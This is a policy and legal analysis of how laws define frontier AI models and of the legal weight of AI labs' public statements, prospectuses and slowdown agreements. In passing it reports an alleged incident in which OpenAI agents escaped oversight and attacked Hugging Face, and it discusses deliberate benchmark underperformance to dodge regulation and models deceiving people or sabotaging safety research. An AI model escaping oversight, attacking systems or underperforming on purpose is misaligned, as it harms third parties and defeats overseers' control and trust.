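Critics object that a fixed threshold will soon cover models nobody would call frontier. Maldonado cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 and warns of a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The warning is fair for a large company with a mediocre model, which will have to write a framework and pay for audits. It is weaker for small companies, because the revenue test exempts them from almost everything except the short report and incident reporting.

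The opposite error, failing to cover a strong model, seems more serious. Strong models distilled or compressed from larger ones may stay below 10^26 FLOP for years, and while they do, no tier of the state laws applies to them.

### The EU's relative test

The EU puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

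The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (quoted in Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). This test is relative, and its wording is almost the same as that of the British government's 2023 definition. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the test.

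According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model when the developer hasn't notified it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

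#### Whether being behind is a defence

Maldonado reads these rules as exempting a developer that shows its model is inferior to the most advanced ones. The procedure is less direct, because the developer has to argue about the model's systemic risk rather than its rank. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could reasonably argue that a model without them can't pose such a risk.

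The developer would still have to show that it was far enough behind. The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or which tests determine this. A lab six months behind has a good case if the phrase means only the top two models, but no case if it includes every model within a year of the best, as in the definition that Brundage and colleagues use for auditing.

Hobbhahn and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's research service, proposed using benchmarks to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities. An evaluator would run each model on a diverse set of tests and combine the results into one weighted score. The weights would come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score matched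 or exceeded that of a chosen reference model. Evaluators could save effort by not giving the remaining tests to a model that did badly on individual ones.

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model in their worked example, which covers more than 30 models and four benchmarks. They chose it only as an illustration. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so a regulator that still used it as the reference today would cover a great many ordinary models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the reference every six months. The threshold would stay fixed between updates, so a rival's launch wouldn't immediately change anyone's legal status.

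Labs normally want high benchmark scores, but under a benchmark test, a lab that wanted to avoid regulation would want its model to score just below the reference. The proposal includes measures against such deliberate underperformance. Commercial pressure should also discourage it, since customers are unlikely to pay for a model that its own developer has presented as mediocre.

#### Relying on a model already judged safe

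The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lightens developers' duties in two ways, both of which depend on how their models compare with others.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or have passed the chapter's full risk assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect new kinds of danger from it. If these conditions hold for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk.

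A lab that is behind its rivals doesn't qualify automatically, because it needs enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and rivals usually keep such details secret. A lab will find it easiest to compare a new model with one of its own. The industry leader could therefore use the rule for a cheaper version of its best model, but a lab in fifth place might not be able to use it for a new model that is its strongest so far.

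The second way depends more directly on the frontier. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft, if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief could download the better model instead. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leader in early December 2026. A closed model six months behind would therefore probably qualify for the exemption, although the case would be harder to make in cybersecurity, where open-weight models are further behind.

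A lab that stays well behind the frontier can therefore have lighter security duties in Europe. How far behind it must stay depends on what open-weight developers publish. If they stopped publishing strong models, the lab could lose the exemption as its models improved.

### Thresholds on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should identify large developers instead of dangerous models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could count only compute spending. Ball has since drafted a statute that defines the covered research in almost the same way.

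They first argue against compute thresholds by citing OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and maths but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They also ask whether a law based on compute should count failed training runs, the compute used to generate training data, and, if a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute used to run it. States could answer differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

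They accept that a law could name dangerous capabilities directly, but think this would encourage developers not to look for them. A company that never tests whether its model can deceive people would have less to report than one that does. This is a strong objection to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, but a weaker one to using general benchmarks, which labs run anyway to sell their models.

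Some risks also don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an employee who sabotages a lab's safety systems, a stolen algorithm that lets another country build powerful models, and many small models working together. A law that covers the company can address all of these. It can also require regular reports on everything the company is building, so nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

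#### Objections and mixed tests

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are near the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. SB 53 guards against similar splitting by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

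They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because new dangers would appear there first. For other companies, they consider separate rules and a large investment in society's defences, but admit they have no very good answer.

The threshold of $1 billion a year in AI spending may also become outdated sooner than its proponents expect. They think a spending threshold would need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the group of companies at the frontier changes slowly. But AI budgets are growing quickly, and companies far from the frontier may soon routinely spend that much.

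The state laws already mix the two approaches. Compute determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer, revenue determines how much it must do, and many of the duties concern security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixtures a sensible intermediate step.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework for a federal law that also combines a compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, with a test of the company's revenue or research spending. The compute threshold is lower than those in the state laws, so it would cover efficient models that they miss, while the company test would exempt most small developers. The spending option would also cover a well-funded startup that has no revenue.

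### Three developers under each definition

Suppose three companies release models in the same month. The leader's model is the best in the world. The follower, a large company, has matched the model that the leader released six months ago. A small company has also matched that older model, by training on its outputs. The last two models are equally capable, so any difference in how the law treats them must come from something other than capability.

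| | Leader | Follower | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute cost | $500 million | $80 million | $8 million |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $15 billion | $4 billion | $60 million |

These are the results, assuming that the older model that the small company copied also counted as a frontier model in New York:

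| Definition | Leader | Follower | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | In | Out | Out |
| California, New York and Illinois today | In, with the stricter duties | Out | Out |
| New York's first version | In | Out | Model in, company out |
| EU AI Act | In | In, unless its objection succeeds | Depends on how compute is counted |
| Spending above $1 billion | In | In | Out |
| Anthropic's framework | In | Probably in | Probably out |
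| Benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the reference | In | In | In |

Every definition covers the leader. The follower shows the weakness of the state laws, which consider a developer's revenue only if it also has a frontier model. The follower has $30 billion in revenue and sells a model as capable as the best in the world six months earlier, but it has no duties under these laws. It is exempt because it trained its model efficiently, not because it lags behind the leader. If it had needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to build the same model, it would have had all the leader's duties.

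In the EU, the follower's model is eight times over the threshold, so the follower has to notify the Commission. It can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, but that argument may not succeed. If it fails, the follower may still be exempt from the security commitment in the Code of Practice because of how capable open-weight models are. Avoiding outside evaluators would be harder, because the natural reference model belongs to the leader and the follower doesn't know enough about it.

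The small company's status in the EU depends on whether the compute used to generate its training text counts toward the threshold. Its own training run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but an introductory passage of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute. If the older model used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to write the training text, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies. The small company may have no way to know the total, because the older model ran on the leader's servers. The Commission could designate the small company's model even if the total were below the threshold.

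*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for the gap left when rules don't count the compute used to train the model being copied. Closing it completely would mean adding the older model's entire training compute to the small company's total, which would put the company above 10^26 FLOP and bring it under the state laws as well. But the same rule would also classify any modest model trained on a few of the older model's answers as a frontier model. New York's first version was better because it required the copy to have similar capabilities, but it also exempted the small companies most likely to make one.

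A law could reasonably leave the small company out, because it has little money for compliance and anyone who wants its model's abilities can already buy them from the leader. But the leader's model comes with safeguards and monitoring, while the small company may have neither, and no state law would make it publish anything about them. Only the benchmark test reliably treats the small company's model like the follower's, which is the right result if the aim is to limit what people can do with AI. The leader matters most if the aim is to watch for dangers nobody has seen before, and the company-based test finds the leader at much lower cost.

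### Updating the definitions

The EU has the most flexible arrangement because the Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It hasn't changed the threshold so far. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also left it at 10^25.

In California, only the legislature can change the numbers in the definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that "frontier model" covers models actually at the frontier. New York will publish yearly reports with any recommended changes to its law starting in 2028, and Illinois will do the same starting in 2029. The three states share one definition, but their definitions could diverge again if they act on different recommendations.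 Maldonado wants Congress to prevent this by having a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on capabilities and revise it regularly.

California's department has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell early if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Compute does well on the first point, and it once made outside checks easier. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when larger pretraining runs drove progress, regulators could track chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict what the next model could do. Now that labs rarely publish their compute, outsiders can't reliably classify a model near the threshold.

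Revenue is simple, and outsiders can check it if a company publishes its accounts, but it provides no information about the company's models. Benchmark results are the easiest measure for outsiders to reproduce once a model is on sale, but a developer can't know them for certain before training. No single measure meets all three of California's criteria, which is a good reason to combine measures.

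### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until 2027. California's law, SB 53, has been in force for most of a year, and the EU's duties for longer, but there is no publicly known fine under SB 53 or case of the Commission designating a model that its developer hadn't reported. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Such a list would be the first official public record of which models are at the EU's version of the frontier.

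The most forceful government action in the United States has come from outside these statutes. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In June, the White House had Anthropic's flagship models shut down within days of a launch. A developer can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue, but it can't check itself against unpublished criteria, so it can't know whether staying behind the leaders would keep its own releases from being blocked.

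## What legal weight a lab's statement carries

The duties in these laws depend on a lab's compute, revenue or capabilities, not on what it says about itself. But a lab can be liable for its statements, depending on what it said, where it said it and who relied on it. A company may have to compensate investors for a serious factual error in a share prospectus, even an innocent one, but may face no legal consequences if its chief executive makes the same error on a podcast.

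### Remarks to investors and interviewers

A promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and neither Moskovitz nor Gwern has described such an exchange with Amodei. US courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if it was clear and someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier" would probably not be clear enough, because it has no measure, threshold or end date.

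The listener could also allege fraud, but would have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth, and that the listener relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. A promise counts as a lie if the speaker never meant to keep it, but not if they meant to keep it and later changed their mind.

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales and spoken promises. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a claim against a company that had sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending not to honour it. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, could in theory sue under the same rule. He would have to show that Amodei did not mean the assurance and gave it before Moskovitz bought his shares. He would also struggle to show a loss, since the shares are now worth far more. Nobody is known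 to have sued over these conversations.

### Blog posts and advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Many state laws use similar tests.

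Courts make an exception for puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Anthropic's description of Claude 3 Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" is probably puffery, because nobody can say what would prove it false, but its claim that Opus scored 50.4% on GPQA Diamond is not. In a June 2026 complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a subscriber challenges an even more specific claim, that two of Anthropic's subscriptions offer five and twenty times more usage than the basic paid one. Anthropic would struggle to call that puffery, because anyone with the usage records can check the ratios.

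A claim to be behind the frontier is hard to challenge for a different reason. Most customers want the best model, so a false claim of restraint would rarely persuade them to buy. The people who seem to have cared most about Anthropic's restraint were employees, donors and investors, and consumer law doesn't protect them in those roles.

Claims about safety are easier to challenge. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. An assurance like this describes what the company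 is doing now, so a court can compare it with the company's records.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta also seeks $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what a judge counts as a violation. If a million users were misled and each counted as one violation, it could reach $2.5 billion.

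Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Neither state is known to have won a judgment.

### Voluntary pledges to a government

A lab that signs a pledge such as the White House Accord has not entered a contract, and no statute penalises it for breaking the pledge. However, the FTC can treat a public pledge as a claim to consumers. It did this with Privacy Shield, a voluntary data-protection programme for US companies, when it charged companies with deception for saying they followed the programme's rules when they didn't.

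By the same reasoning, a lab that signed the Accord and then advertised an independent auditor it didn't have could face an FTC case. If it knowingly told a federal official the same thing, it might also be committing a crime. A lab that hired a lenient auditor would face little legal risk, because the Accord's terms are loose.

The day after the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over dangers to consumers. It planned to demand documents and make executives testify, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The investigation is based on the federal law against unfair or deceptive practices. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that an unnamed FTC official said the agency was not telling the labs to stop. In early October the FTC had not said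 whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53 makes some statements about safety enforceable wherever a lab makes them. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Only for large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their published frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

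The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk therefore doesn't cover a lab's false claim to be six months behind its rivals, unless the lab uses that claim to argue that its models pose no such risk.

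Amendments to the bill weakened these rules before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

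One reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the ban would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The worry is reasonable for interviews, where companies can safely say nothing, but it applies less to the framework and transparency reports, which large developers have to publish.

#### The complaint against OpenAI

A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, even if it has said nothing false. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI was therefore required to have special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

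OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The company read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

The ambiguity helps OpenAI more with the charge about its statements than with the charge that it failed to follow the framework. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed that it had complied, the good-faith exemption would protect its statements saying so. But the exemption covers only statements, so a court that read the framework as the Midas Project does could still find that OpenAI had failed to follow it.

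California's attorney general is not known to have acted on the allegation. The title page of his November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

#### Rewriting a framework

A company may lawfully rewrite its own framework because it owes nobody a particular version. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, even requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

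The public may therefore learn of a change after it has taken effect. Suppose a lab's framework forbids releasing a certain model without a safeguard. The lab drops the rule on 5 March, releases the model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 1 April. The lab appears to have obeyed the law, provided it made the change before the release and didn't tell anyone in the meantime that the old rule still applied. If it had instead dropped the rule on 15 March, the release would have broken the framework then in force.

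The justification doesn't have to persuade anyone. The law doesn't let the attorney general reject a new framework for being weaker than the old one, though a false justification could violate the ban on misleading statements.

Consumer law limits retroactive changes to a company's promises. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. Similarly, a lab that promised customers never to train on their files would risk breaking the law if it rewrote the promise and trained on files it already had. The lab could much more easily withdraw a promise about models it has not yet built.

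### A prospectus

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 and publicly on 26 October. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that SEC staff can ask a company to substantiate its business claims or expand its discussion of risks. But their review doesn't certify that the document is true.

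Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company knew about the error. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defense.

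The damages depend on how far the shares have fallen. Someone who bought at Anthropic's offer price of $83 and sold at $75 could recover at most $8 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had other causes. If the same buyer sold at $90, they would recover nothing, however misleading the prospectus was.

Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has shielded public companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. It protects a statement if it comes with meaningful warnings or if the investor can't prove the company knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the safe harbour doesn't cover the plans in Anthropic's prospectus. Courts may still dismiss a claim if specific warnings in the prospectus kept the forecast from misleading investors.

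Statements of opinion have some protection too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know.

These rules encourage companies to write about risk at length. Anthropic's filing runs to 335 pages, and nearly a third of them cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One listed risk is that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in the passage Yeni Şafak quotes. Writing "could" does not always protect a company from lawsuits. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing a misuse of data as a mere possibility after it had happened. Anthropic reduced its risk of a similar suit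 by also disclosing the delay it had already made.

### Three sentences under these tests

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay, in nearly these words, that it does not wish to advance capabilities. A stronger model released later would not disprove that wish. Outsiders would need evidence, such as internal messages, that the company wanted the opposite when it wrote the sentence. Consumers would also have to show that the wish mattered to their purchase. The sentence would be riskier in a prospectus, because investors would expect the company's plans to match it. In its prospectus, Anthropic takes the opposite position, that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models.

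"We will delay if we lead" summarizes a clause in Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If the clause were in a framework published under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty for ignoring it. But Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for that law and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking Appendix A alone might carry no penalty. Anthropic could also lawfully avoid the promise by deleting the clause. It would face more legal risk if it publicly denied having a lead while its own records showed one, because the denial could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

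"We have delayed pretraining" carries the most legal weight because it is a factual claim about something the lab has done. If the delay Anthropic reported in its prospectus never happened, or was caused by a technical failure rather than security, investors could sue under section 11 without proving intent, provided the misstatement was material and the shares fell.

Amodei repeated the claim in his essay of 30 November, after the shares had begun trading. Investors who sued over the essay would have to use Rule 10b-5 and prove that he lied or was reckless. The safe harbour might cover his plan to start training in January, but not his statement that the company had already postponed the training. Neither document obliges Anthropic to wait longer than it wants to.

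### Agreements to slow down together

Any lab may lawfully slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so Anthropic needed no permission for its November delay. It might need permission to agree with OpenAI on the same delay.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an output restriction, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably fail. Labs that did safety research together but set their own development schedules would be in a much better legal position.

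An older case is discouraging for the labs. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, because competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

Some lawyers think a pacing agreement could still be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that led to slower releases.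 Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both views.

Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The carmakers had held back a benefit to the public, whereas the labs would hold back capabilities to reduce a danger. That difference would help the labs under a rule of reason, but not if a court treated the agreement as illegal in itself.

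#### The *Buist* lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

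The complaint describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it cites no leaked documents. On this theory, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' supportive replies were the acceptance. The plaintiffs also use his remark that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky. They use Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as evidence that the company went ahead anyway.

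The case looks weak on the main point, because agreeing that the industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing to slow one's own company. The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show what they lost, since all of the labs except SpaceXAI are known to have released strong new models in the following weeks. Their best evidence may be a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But he was talking about safety work, which doesn't necessarily involve an agreement on pace. No ruling in the case is known.

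A conditional public pledge could cause legal trouble even without an agreement between labs, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after the company used a public call with analysts to signal that it would stop a price war if its only rival did. A lab that announces it will slow down if its competitors do makes a similar kind of offer, though for a very different reason. Slowing down without setting that condition does not raise this problem.

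#### Exemptions and official guidance

By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he thinks the combination would protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

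Officials have been more open to cooperation on safety itself. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held that post, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Both pointed to existing law, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether labs may agree on release dates or capability limits.

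A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge a proposed plan. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. Labs that register a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act get more protection from such plaintiffs. Courts must then apply the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. But Holland & Knight consider the protection only partial for a pacing agreement.

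A law requiring every frontier lab to slow down would avoid most of the difficulty, because the labs could comply without an agreement with one another. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).
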